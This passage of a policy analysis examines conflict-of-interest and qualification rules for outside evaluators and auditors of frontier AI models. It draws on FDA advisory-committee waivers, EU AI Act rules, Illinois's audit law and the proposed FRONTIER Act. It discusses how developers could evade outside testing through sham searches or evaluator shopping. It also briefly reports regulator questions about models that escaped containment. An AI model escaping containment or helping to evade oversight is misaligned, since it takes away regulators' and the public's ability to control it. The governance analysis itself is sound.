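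Limiting conflict-of-interest waivers can also leave committee seats empty. As many as 24% of seats were vacant in the 2012 fiscal year, while the cap on waivers was still in force, according to Pink Sheet's *Conflict of Interest Reform*. Slow appointments can have the same effect, so the cap may explain only part of that figure. Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Conflict Of Interest Waivers Get Support From Study* reports that a separate study for the FDA found that building committees free of conflicts would be expensive and slow, and perhaps impossible in some specialties.

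Lurie and colleagues were more optimistic. Seven of the 16 committees they studied kept conflicts to 20% of appearances or less, and they took this as a sign that the FDA could find enough independent experts if it tried. Both views may be right for different specialties. GAO found that the FDA granted 24 waivers to its cancer drug committee between June 2018 and September 2024, but none to nine other drug committees. Pink Sheet reports that the cancer committee received six waivers for a single three-day meeting. A uniform cap would therefore have been hardest on the fields where experts work most closely with industry.

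Waivers remained uncommon after Congress removed the cap. In each fiscal year from 2015 to 2024, the FDA gave them to fewer than 4% of meeting participants. The two committees that review opioid painkillers invited members 496 times over 17 meetings, with 15 recusals and one waiver. These counts leave out experts who never applied because they expected a conflict.

### FDA policy since 2025

The FDA's published rules are incomplete. In 2019 it withdrew a guide that set out ten steps for deciding whether a member had a conflict and, if so, could still take part. GAO found in March 2026 that the agency had not replaced it, more than 13 years after Congress required new guidance. Outsiders can read the reasons for a waiver, but they can't easily tell whether officials treat similar cases alike.

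In April 2025 the agency's commissioner announced that the agency would remove industry representatives from the committees where the law allowed. These representatives do not vote, so the change addressed the appearance of industry influence more than the effect of that influence on votes.

Acting FDA commissioner Kyle Diamantas restored the routine use of advisory committees in 2026, but one of the first panels raised concerns about conflicts of interest. It met in July to consider whether pharmacies should be able to prepare certain peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. Seven members had ties to peptide businesses, according to BioCentury's *Peptides, RP1 advisory committees will test FDA's credibility* (2026), and RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reports that FDA staff raised concerns internally. Fidler's *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (2026) reports that the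 panel narrowly backed wider use of four peptides despite a lack of substantive evidence that they were safe or effective. A few members with ties could have decided such a close vote, though the result does not show that they did.

The FDA also began a national drive in September to recruit scientists and consumer representatives for current and expected vacancies on all its committees (FDA, 2026).

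Members who speak for patients and consumers can also have industry ties, which Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) studied in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*. (Kanter published the 2014 study as Pham-Kanter.) At nearly 40% of meetings between 2013 and 2022, at least one such member was active in a group that took industry money, according to HealthDay's *FDA Patient, Consumer Reps Often Tied To Pharma-Funded Groups* (2026). At one drug review in ten, the money came from the maker of the drug under discussion. These ties often went undisclosed, and federal ethics law does not require members to recuse themselves because of them. AI evaluators whose donors have invested in a developer are in a similar position.

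Financial checks also miss biases unrelated to money. PharmaVoice reports that conflicts on the FDA's vaccine committee fell from 11% to zero, while some new members of the agency's committees were accused of promoting fringe scientific ideas.

### An invented example with 100 auditors

Suppose 100 people in the world can audit a frontier model and five developers need audits. Forty of these people own shares in one of the developers, another 20 left one within the past year, and another ten earn consulting fees from one. Each group is split evenly among the five developers. The remaining 30 people have no such ties.

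In this invented example, only 35 of the 100 can lead the hardest tests. People mostly learn this skill at developers, so 20 of the 35 own shares in a developer and ten recently left one. The other five have no ties.

A government that wanted complete independence might exclude everyone with a tie to any developer. If it added one rule at a time, the pool would shrink like this:

| Rule added | People left | Leaders left |
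|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 35 |
| No shares in any developer | 60 | 15 |
| No job at any developer in the past year | 40 | 5 |
| No fees from any developer | 30 | 5 |

The three rules remove 70% of the people but 86% of the leaders. The ban on fees removes ten people, none of them leaders, while the ban on shares removes 20 leaders.

Other approaches keep more people. The next table shows who could audit one of the five developers, called Company A.

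| Approach | People left | Leaders left | Shareholders among those left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion for a tie to any developer | 30 | 5 | 0 |
| Disclosure only | 100 | 35 | 40 |
| Recusal for a tie to Company A | 86 | 29 | 32 |
| Recusal for a tie to Company A or shares in a rival | 54 | 13 | 0 |
| Sale of all shares, plus recusal for other ties to Company A | 74 | 23 | 0 |

The last row assumes that half the shareholders, including half the leaders among them, are willing and able to sell. The real proportion could be much lower. If nobody sold, this approach would leave the same 54 people as the row above.

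The differences grow when all five companies need an audit at once. If each audit needs five leaders, the five audits need 25. Exclusion leaves five leaders, enough for one company. A recusal rule that also counts shares in rivals leaves 15 who can work somewhere, enough for three companies. The sale rule leaves exactly 25. Disclosure and the narrower recusal rule keep all 35 available, although under recusal nobody can audit a company they have a tie to.

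The drug studies suggest that recusal for ties to Company A should come first, since Pham-Kanter found the clearest bias among advisers with ties only to the company under review. The studies give less support for excluding people who own shares in a rival. Neither Lurie and colleagues nor Pham-Kanter found that advisers judged a competitor's drug more harshly, which is the bias to expect from someone like Helen, the former safety researcher, if she audited a rival of her old employer. But the FDA treats shares in a competitor as a possible conflict, and a bad report could help rivals more in an industry with only five leading companies.

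Asking people to sell their shares is therefore a sensible starting point, as long as enough of them can. If that leaves too few people to lead the tests, a government could grant waivers to particular shareholders and publish its reasons before the audit begins, as the FDA must. It could limit waivers to tests that nobody else can lead and have a second group repeat those tests. A fixed yearly cap on waivers would be risky because the government cannot know in advance how many tests will need someone with a conflict.

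## The European Union's rules for outside evaluators and expert advisers

The European Union has set out what developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models should do when no suitable auditor is available. Its 2024 AI Act requires these developers to evaluate their models and reduce "systemic risks", such as the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

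A code of practice drafted by independent experts fills in the details. Its safety chapter, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), sets out when developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) should bring in outside evaluators. According to EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the Commission and the member states consider the Code an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show compliance some other way. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. According to their statement in Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the chapter's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would face the systemic-risk rules.

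### When outsiders must test a model

A company that signs the Code must have qualified independent evaluators test its model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. Every signatory has to consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation.

A company can skip the outside tests if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an existing one. The company must foresee no materially different way the new model could cause harm, find that it scores no higher than the existing model on quick tests, and know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. This saves scarce evaluators from retesting minor updates, but a much more capable model should not qualify.

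The company can also go ahead without outsiders if it searches for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any.

### Who counts as qualified and independent

An "adequately qualified" evaluator needs significant expertise in the risk, and skill and experience in testing models. It must also have suitable information security and agree to protect any commercial secrets it needs to see.

The Code does not define "significant" expertise, but it lists signs of expertise for evaluation teams, including a relevant PhD or equivalent research experience, three years of relevant work, and having designed a recognised test for the risk. Helen, who spent five years designing safety tests at a frontier developer, would easily qualify. Ruth, the IT auditor who has never tested a language model, could help a team that tests for hacking but could not run the test alone. Having designed a test is the best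 evidence on the list because it is a sample of the work. A PhD in virology suggests that someone can judge a model's answers, but not that they can elicit all the information it can provide.

An independent evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and must be free of its control when reaching conclusions. The Code sets no limit on fees or shareholdings, so Helen might not count as financially dependent on her old employer if her shares in it were a small part of her savings.

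Evaluators may also have to pass a background check. The Code calls for checks on employees and contractors who might be able to read or change an unreleased model's weights, but does not specify what should disqualify someone.

Once appointed, evaluators are entitled to adequate access, information and time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests, five times as long as SecureBio had with OpenAI's Astra model. After release, the company must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who test responsibly, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These terms should make evaluators less afraid of losing access, although the company still chooses who gets it.

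### What happens when a search fails

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in June and needs outside biologists to test it. The exception would work like this:

1. The developer starts looking early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days. It must promptly notify any evaluators it identifies.
2. It checks the candidates against the Code's conditions and appoints a group that meets them.
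3. If it can't appoint anyone, it relies on its own staff's tests.
4. It considers how much less certain the results are without an outside check, and decides whether the risk is still acceptable. If not, it must restrict or postpone the release, add safeguards and assess the model again.
5. It explains the failed search in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

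The fourth step is supposed to give the developer a reason to search properly. Suppose a developer has promised not to release a model that can complete more than 20% of a set of dangerous biology tasks, and its staff measure 14%. If outsiders who tested earlier models got results up to eight points higher than the staff did, the true figure for this model could be 22%, so the developer should hold it back.

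The exception is sensible because a strict requirement could block a safe model when every qualified team is busy, or lead developers to hire unqualified evaluators whose approval would mean little.

But developers should rarely need the exception. As a rough illustration, suppose ten developers each release three models a year that need outside tests for all four risks, which makes 120 evaluations. If each evaluation takes one team 20 business days, and a team works 230 days a year, 11 teams could do them all, and three could do all the weapons tests. In practice, demand would be more uneven, because rival developers often release models within weeks of each other. Still, a developer that plans ahead should usually find an evaluator, so repeated failed searches would be suspicious.

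### How a developer could abuse the exception

A developer that wanted to avoid outside tests could make its search for evaluators fail, because it sets the terms and judges the candidates itself. It could offer a very low fee, insist on contract terms that serious evaluators refuse, interpret "significant" expertise so strictly that nobody qualifies, or reject a critical group over a minor conflict of interest. The Code also sets no figure for the extra uncertainty, so the developer in the example could add one point instead of eight and release the model at 15%.

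The AI Office might not learn of a developer's failed search for outside evaluators until after the release. Developers normally have to submit the full report by the release date, but the AI Office can let them submit it up to 15 business days later. They must still send an interim report on time, but it doesn't have to explain the failed search.

A sham search would leave evidence, because evaluators know whether a developer contacted them and what it offered. The AI Office could ask them, and compare those offers with the terms given by developers that did find an evaluator. It could detect a sham more easily if developers had to report a failed search before release and list who applied and why they were rejected.

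### Accrediting or scoring evaluators

Sham searches would also be harder if someone other than the developer decided who was qualified. While the Code was still a draft, *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025), a paper for the European think tank interface, proposed an accreditation scheme overseen by the AI Office. It also proposed outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. The final Code has a similar exemption but no accreditation scheme.

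Soder and Oueslati argue that evaluators have so much freedom in testing a model that a developer could bias its own results. They point out that EU law already requires outside checks on syringes and boilers. Accreditation would make developers more confident about sharing secrets with evaluators. Small companies that build products on a model would benefit too, since they can rarely make a large developer prove that its model is safe. A firm requirement would also give new evaluators a reason to enter the market.

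Some of their historical examples are less convincing. They cite Enron and Wirecard, a German payments company, as reasons not to rely on internal testing. But large, licensed outside audit firms also failed in both cases, approving the companies' accounts for years.

If the AI Office published a list of accredited evaluators, it could check whether a developer had contacted everyone on it. But a short list could make the shortage worse. If the list had only two biology groups and both were busy, a developer could honestly report a failed search even though a capable group outside the list had time to do the work. Accreditation would therefore work better as one way to qualify than as the only way.

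The AI Office is working on a milder measure, a proposed system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence, described in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Experts from 19 organisations discussed the proposal at a workshop in July 2026 and suggested clarifying the criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office published its response in October but may still change its views.

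According to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), the AI Office chose participants partly for their experience evaluating these models, so some of them probably commented on criteria that will apply to their own organisations.

### The scientific panel

A scientific panel also advises the AI Office. The panel can formally warn the office about a dangerous model if a majority of members agree, and a third of them can back a request for information from a developer, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

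The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) invited experts to apply between June and September 2025. Most of its conditions come from *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025).

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Expertise | Up-to-date scientific, technical or sociotechnical knowledge of AI or its effects. The areas in the call included model evaluation, risk assessment and technical safeguards |
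| Independence | During their term, members may not work for any AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence |
| Declaration of interests | Members declare anything that could reasonably seem to compromise their independence, including relevant facts about close family. The Commission publishes the declarations |
| Nationality | One to three members from each EU country and from Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, if suitable people apply. At least four-fifths of members must come from these countries |
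| Size | At most 60 members |
| Term | Two years, renewable |

The independence rule covers all AI providers, not only frontier developers, but it has no cooling-off period and does not explicitly ban owning shares. Helen could join soon after leaving her job. She would have to declare her shares, and the Commission could keep her off tasks that involved her old employer.

The nationality rule can exclude good candidates for reasons unrelated to trust or skill. Seven countries, including Germany and France, already have three members, so a fourth German could not join. People from the rest of the world, including the United States and Britain, can fill at most 12 of the 60 seats, and they already hold 11. But the panel is more open to foreigners than the American clearance system. Lin, the Chinese biologist who cannot get a US clearance, could apply, and the panel already has a Chinese member.

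### The members and their ties

The Commission appointed all 60 panel members in June 2026. According to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*, most work at universities, and others work in public bodies, independent research or civil society. They include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI; Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI employee and the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*; and Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research. The Center for AI Safety announced that its researcher Mantas Mazeika had also joined (CAIS, 2026).

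Members serve in a personal capacity, and the independence rule covers their own jobs and contracts. It does not clearly cover a contract between a member's employer and a developer, such as Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI. The public must therefore rely on members' declarations to learn about such ties, and on the Commission to act on them.

Before the appointments, commentators disagreed about how much ties to industry should matter. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* argued that AI companies had put so much money into universities and think tanks that the Commission could not manage the resulting conflicts of interest. It also warned that developers could get decisions overturned in court if the panel was not impartial. Tech Policy Press' *Europe’s advanced AI strategy depends on a scientific panel* argued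 that many of the best experts have research grants or testing contracts from industry, and that this is acceptable if enough members have no such ties and the panel is impartial as a group.

The second argument is stronger for votes than for the panel's daily work. A formal warning needs 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled, so a few biased members could rarely decide the result. But the Commission can give a task to one lead member and two contributors, and a single biased member could strongly influence a group of three.

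The appointees' ties do not appear to have caused a public dispute. The Commission did face criticism that month over a separate adviser, Siemens chair Jim Hagemann Snabe, whom it had chosen to advise on industrial uses of AI (Haeck, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism*).

Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor and panel member, is also the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The panel also advises the office but is meant to be independent of it.

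### Experts who test models for the Commission

The Commission can also evaluate a model itself and appoint outside experts to do the work, including members of the panel. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires the Commission to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI provider, and any contracts between the two over at least the previous 12 months. Neither kind of tie automatically disqualifies an expert, so the Commission can appoint groups that have recently worked for developers.

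Developers can object to an expert, but an objection can end the appointment only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the legal criteria. A developer would therefore struggle to remove a critic over a vague concern.

Under the regulation, experts working for the Commission also don't depend on a developer's goodwill for access, because the Commission can demand as much access as the developer's own employees have. It can also order the developer to stop recording what the testers do, which prevents the developer from studying the tests.

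### Bodies that assess high-risk systems

The AI Act sets stricter entry requirements for organisations that check certain "high-risk" systems, such as some facial recognition tools. A national authority must approve these organisations, known as notified bodies, before they can start work. Article 31 of the Act requires them to have enough staff who know the relevant kinds of AI, the data and the legal requirements. They must be independent of the system's developer, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. They may not help design or sell such systems. Like certifiers under ISO/IEC 42006, they also may not do consultancy work that compromises their independence.

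An organisation may therefore need official approval to check a facial recognition system but not to test whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon. This is partly because notified bodies come from the EU's long-established product safety system, while regulators have no settled standard for approving frontier evaluators.

### What applies in December 2026

| Rule | Position |
|---|---|
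| Developers must assess and reduce systemic risks | In force since August 2025, but models already on the market then have until August 2027 |
| The AI Office can demand information, test models and impose fines | In force since August 2026 |
| Developers must use qualified outside evaluators | A commitment by companies that sign the Code |
| Rules for the panel and for experts who test models | In force |
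| Scores for outside evaluators | Proposed |
| Requirements for high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's global annual revenue, whichever is greater, according to Mondaq's *European Commission releases mandatory template for public disclosure of AI training data*. Because the Code is voluntary, the AI Office would have to show a breach of the Act itself to fine a developer.

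The Commission began enforcement in late August by sending information requests to more than 30 AI companies (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some of the requests covered independent outside evaluations. The panel has since contributed questions to requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that escaped containment, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission does not appear to have fined a frontier developer under these rules yet, or to have ruled publicly on whether a failed search for evaluators was genuine.

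## Illinois's audit law and the federal FRONTIER Act

The EU leaves developers to judge whether an outside evaluator is qualified, and Illinois does much the same for auditors. Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's law on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had safety laws for large AI developers, but Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would go further and require a federal licence for anyone assessing the largest developers.

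### What Illinois requires of an auditor

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. From January 2028, each developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The developer must also hire an auditor every year to check that it has complied.

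The auditor must have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment must not depend on the result.

The law creates no licence, register or exam for auditors, so nobody has to approve them before they begin work. CNHI reports that John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, complained in May that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Lawmakers then clarified that auditors need experience of hiring AI safety experts, but the developer still decides whether an auditor has it.

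The state could object only afterwards. The version the Illinois Senate passed lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million from a developer that fails to get the required audit, and up to $3 million for later violations. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue.

### Whether an accounting firm or an evaluation group would qualify

Ruth, the IT auditor who has never tested a language model, might work for a large accounting firm. Her firm knows how to check a company against a written plan, and it could gain the required experience by contracting with a few frontier safety researchers. The law does not specify how many experts the firm needs or explicitly require them to work on the audit.

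The firm's business ties could be a bigger problem. Owning shares in a developer would clearly disqualify it, but the law does not define "financial interest". Accenture, for example, promotes Anthropic's tools to other companies, and a court might or might not consider that a financial interest.

An evaluation group such as METR employs the right experts and has already assessed whole companies. It may find it harder to meet the law's other requirement, that audits follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase American accountants use for their own rules. It could learn accountants' methods or work with an accounting firm.

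James and Chase Malackowski, who run an AI assurance company, are more doubtful. In an article in The Korea Times, they argue that the law forbids the research relationships many evaluation groups have with developers. But the law bans financial interests, not research ties, so a group that takes no money from a developer should usually pass. The Malackowskis are right that no board admits auditors or disciplines bad ones. They expect the law to create demand, which would benefit their own company, and institutions to form in response, as Underwriters Laboratories did in Chicago in 1894 to test electrical products.

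Both kinds of organisation would therefore probably qualify, but so might much weaker ones.

Helen, the former safety researcher who still owns shares in her old employer, could not audit the company on her own. If she joined an audit firm, the ban would probably apply to the firm's financial interests and not to hers. The firm could then assign her to the audit if it disclosed her conflict, because the report must name everyone involved and describe any conflicts. The lead auditor must sign the report.

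### The FRONTIER Act's two kinds of audit

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. It would require "large" developers to have a yearly compliance audit, and "very large" developers to have both that audit and an ongoing assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO). Both groups include only developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

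| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER compliance audit | FRONTIER IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's size | More than $500 million in revenue in a year | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| What the auditor judges | Whether the developer obeyed the law and its own framework | Whether the developer followed its own framework | Whether the framework and safeguards are good enough |
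| Permission needed | None | None | Federal licence |
| Competence | Demonstrated competence, and experience of hiring frontier safety experts | The same | Commerce Department reviews the qualifications of staff and subcontractors |
| Ties | No financial interest between auditor and developer | The same | Independence from the AI industry |
| Pay | May not depend on the result | The same | Left to regulations |
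| Reports | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months |

The FRONTIER Act's clause on compliance auditors is nearly a copy of the Illinois one. Auditors' reports would also have to name the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest. But auditors could follow generally accepted "approaches" instead of "standards", which may suit evaluation groups better. Auditors would also have an explicit right of access to the developer's staff and systems as well as its documents.

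A developer with a weak plan, such as one that promises only a day of hacking tests, can get a good result from a compliance audit, just as it can from an ISO/IEC 42001 audit. An IVO would have to ask whether one day of testing was enough.

King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill but points out a gap. A developer has to pass both the revenue and the spending thresholds to count as very large, so a company that had spent $12 billion but sold nothing would not need an IVO. King would make either threshold sufficient.

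### How an organisation would get an IVO licence

The FRONTIER Act would create a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, with 180 days to write the licensing rules. An applicant would have to submit a plan covering:

- how it will assess a developer's framework, safeguards and management
- how it will recommend fixes and check that the developer makes them
- how it will keep its methods up to date
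- which subcontractors it will use
- the technical qualifications of its own staff and of the subcontractors.

The bill sets no minimum qualifications, so the regulations could require anything from a degree to samples of earlier tests. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that every part of the plan is adequate. Panels of experts could help, but they, like exam writers, would have to judge methods that specialists still dispute.

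The standard that IVOs must apply is even harder to test. Under the bill, safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. In a simplified example, a model is worth $1 billion to society but might cause a $200 billion disaster. If the chance of disaster is 1%, the expected loss is $2 billion and the model fails, but at 0.1% the expected loss is $200 million and it passes. The verdict depends on a probability that nobody can yet measure well, and on a forecast of benefits that neither accountants nor safety researchers are trained to make.

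The Under Secretary must also find that the applicant has shown its independence from "the artificial intelligence industry", a much broader requirement than independence from one client. IVOs would have to report where their money comes from and check their own staff and leaders for ties to the industry.

A strict reading of this rule could exclude almost everyone. An IVO funded by developers' fees clearly depends on the industry. METR refuses such fees, but some of its supporters have invested in a developer. In the earlier example of 100 auditors, excluding everyone with a tie to any developer removed 30 of the 35 people who could lead the hardest tests. The regulations would therefore matter more than the bill's wording, especially since the bill bans financial interests and results-based pay only for compliance audits.

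### How an IVO could lose its licence

The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence after any of these findings:

| Finding | Invented example |
|---|---|
| The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate | It listed experts who had never agreed to work for it |
| It departs from the plan in a way that seriously weakens its work | It promised its own hacking tests but relied on the developer's |
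| A change compromises its independence from the industry | An AI company buys a stake in it |
| Models it verified fall short on reducing catastrophic risk | It approved safeguards that users easily got round |
| New technology has made its methods obsolete | It tests single chatbots after developers have moved to teams of agents |
| It breaks its other duties under the bill | It takes more than 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the government |

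The finding on obsolete methods deals with a weakness of AAIA and AIGP, the certificates that holders can renew for years without another exam.

The rule on failed models is unusual because it judges assessors by how their work turns out. An IVO could keep its licence if it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate fix, and the model failed because the developer did not make that fix. This would give assessors a reason to report problems even when they want to please a client. But if only three IVOs existed, officials might hesitate to close one and leave its clients without an assessor.

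### Subcontractors and signatures

An IVO could hire specialists for parts of an assessment but would remain responsible for the whole. So an accounting firm could hold the licence and pay one evaluation group to test for biological risks and another to test for hacking.

Subcontractors must meet the same requirements on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality, which could shut out Helen. Brundage and colleagues suggested subcontracting as a way to use people who had recently left a developer, but under the bill a subcontractor's shares could be as much of a problem as the IVO's own.

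The IVO's lead partner must sign each report and certify that it is accurate and leaves out nothing important. The partner also certifies that the IVO was qualified, had no conflicts of interest as the regulations define them, and followed the rules. The report goes to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot withhold an unfavorable one, as Anthropic could have done with METR's review in the spring.

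The penalties for a false signature are weaker. The bill sets fines for developers but none for IVOs, whose main risk is losing their licence. It also protects a licensed IVO from lawsuits if a model it assessed causes a catastrophe, except where the IVO's wilful misconduct led to death or serious injury. Large firms might refuse the work without this protection, since one disaster could bankrupt them, but it also means that a merely careless IVO would owe the victims nothing.

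### The missing background check

Neither the Illinois law nor the FRONTIER Act requires auditors to pass a background check. The Under Secretary could probably require one for IVOs under a power to make "any other rules reasonably necessary" to run the licensing system.

Developers may protect themselves with security protocols. For compliance audits under either text, these can include limits on taking notes or copying documents, and a requirement to read documents on the developer's premises. The examples all limit how auditors handle information, but the lists are not exhaustive, so a developer could also insist on vetting each auditor and cite a vague security concern to reject a critic.

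A developer would have less freedom to restrict an IVO, because its protocols would have to be reasonable and narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO would also have to report any material limit on its access, so the government would at least learn that the developer had kept someone out.

The bill has no citizenship rule, so an IVO could employ Lin, the Chinese biologist who cannot get a US clearance. Export law might still keep her from some weapons tests. But the bill gives assessors no way to get classified information, even though they must judge the risk that a model helps someone build a nuclear weapon. An IVO would need staff or subcontractors who already have clearances, or would have to rely on government testers.

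### Whether enough firms could qualify

The newsletter amuse on X compares the proposed licence to a rule under which only three firms may inspect bridges and each appointment takes nine months. It argues that a shortage of assessors could block new companies as effectively as a ban, although it accepts that small developers would not need an IVO. It calls for IVOs to publish their waiting times and give written reasons when they reject a developer's safeguards, and for developers to be able to take valid evidence from one assessor to another.

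The bill's sponsors anticipated a shortage of IVOs, so developers would not need one until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO able to take on a client. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on how many IVOs existed, whether they could meet demand and how independent they were.

The FRONTIER Act would require very large developers to have an IVO one year after the first IVO is licensed. If that IVO had staff for only one client and there were five very large developers, the other four could face fines of up to $1 million a day unless more IVOs had opened by then. The EU's Code of Practice excuses a developer that searches for an evaluator and fails to appoint one, but the FRONTIER Act has no such exception. A better trigger would be enough licensed capacity to serve every developer that needs an IVO.

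Officials could also set the standard so high that nobody qualified, or never grant a licence, in which case the duty to hire an IVO would never begin.

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, would have the government review the most advanced models itself instead of relying on a private market. A government reviewer would not depend on fees, but it would have to recruit from the same few experts.

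### Whether developers should choose their assessor

The bill lets each developer choose among the licensed IVOs. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that IVOs would have a financial reason to be lenient if developers selected and paid them.

King replies that an IVO would need a good reputation to attract clients and could lose its licence for biased or shoddy work. Fathom, the non-profit that promotes licensed AI auditors, makes a similar case for competing verifiers whose licences the government can revoke. The argument from reputation is weak. King expects developers to avoid assessors that are slow, incompetent or expensive, but they could avoid a thorough one for the same reasons.

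The threat of losing a licence is a better answer, but it may not be enough by itself. Gujarat's certified pollution auditors still filed false reports until a reform that included independent repeat measurements.

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. If officials gave a random share of these assessments to a second IVO, assessors would know that a rival might expose a lenient report. The bill does not require this, and the developer might still get to choose the second IVO.

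### Whether insurers would judge better

LawAI proposes instead that developers be required to buy liability insurance, so that the insurer loses money if it misjudges the risk. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for $10 billion, and the true chance of a disaster that large is one in 1,000 a year. The insurer would pay out an average of $10 million a year. If a lenient evaluator put the chance at one in 10,000, the insurer might charge only $1 million and lose an average of $9 million a year. It would therefore have a financial reason to hire an accurate evaluator and to check that person's skills and ties to the developer.

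The weakness is that disasters are rare. In this example there is a 98% chance that none happens in 20 years (0.999 to the 20th power), so an insurer that charged too little would probably look successful for decades. Its lower prices could also win customers from a more careful rival. If a disaster cost more than the insurer could pay, the insurer would go bankrupt and someone else would bear the remaining cost.

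Trout (2024) proposes requiring developers to pay a fee for each large training run, priced according to risk, and recommends basing it on effective computing power, which officials could measure more easily than danger. But if the fee depended on computing power alone, a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one for a run of the same size.

Insurers also lack the information to price AI risk, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. They cannot see which models their customers run or whether the promised safeguards exist. CSIS adds that insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature and never developed good ways to verify customers' security. CSIS was writing about companies that use AI, whereas a law could force the few frontier developers to open their records. But insurers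 would still need people who could interpret those records, so they would compete with IVOs for the same experts.

Insurance could work better alongside a licence than in place of one. The government would decide which assessors were competent, and the insurer would choose among them and pay those it chose.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has proposed a version to Congress that does not require a licence. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes the draft, which Politico revealed on 16 October. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically review each developer and its models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the outcome. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have 72 hours to report it to the department, which could then ask a federal judge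 to halt the model.

Registration would let the government identify evaluators but not refuse weak ones. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, calls licensing "the bare minimum" for preventing a race to the bottom. Bullock expects that without licensing, auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

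Bullock also likes that the draft would keep auditors in place continuously, and thinks its provisions on their access to information are better than the FRONTIER Act's. Overall, Bullock considers the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode is more critical. Calvin would like a better auditing section, but objects most to the limits on state laws and to how hard it would be for the government to stop a dangerous model.

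Those limits make the choice of evaluator more important. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz argues that an evaluator picked by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. If that evaluator were lenient, officials might never have the evidence to go to court.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. Anthropic planned to propose requirements for evaluators and was still considering how to stop "evaluator shopping", in which a developer looks for a lenient evaluator. It would also reword the draft to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators.

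### Where the bills stand

The Illinois audit requirement is law but will not apply for another year. The FRONTIER Act has not passed either chamber of Congress. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes Anthropic's proposed bill as an early, private draft.

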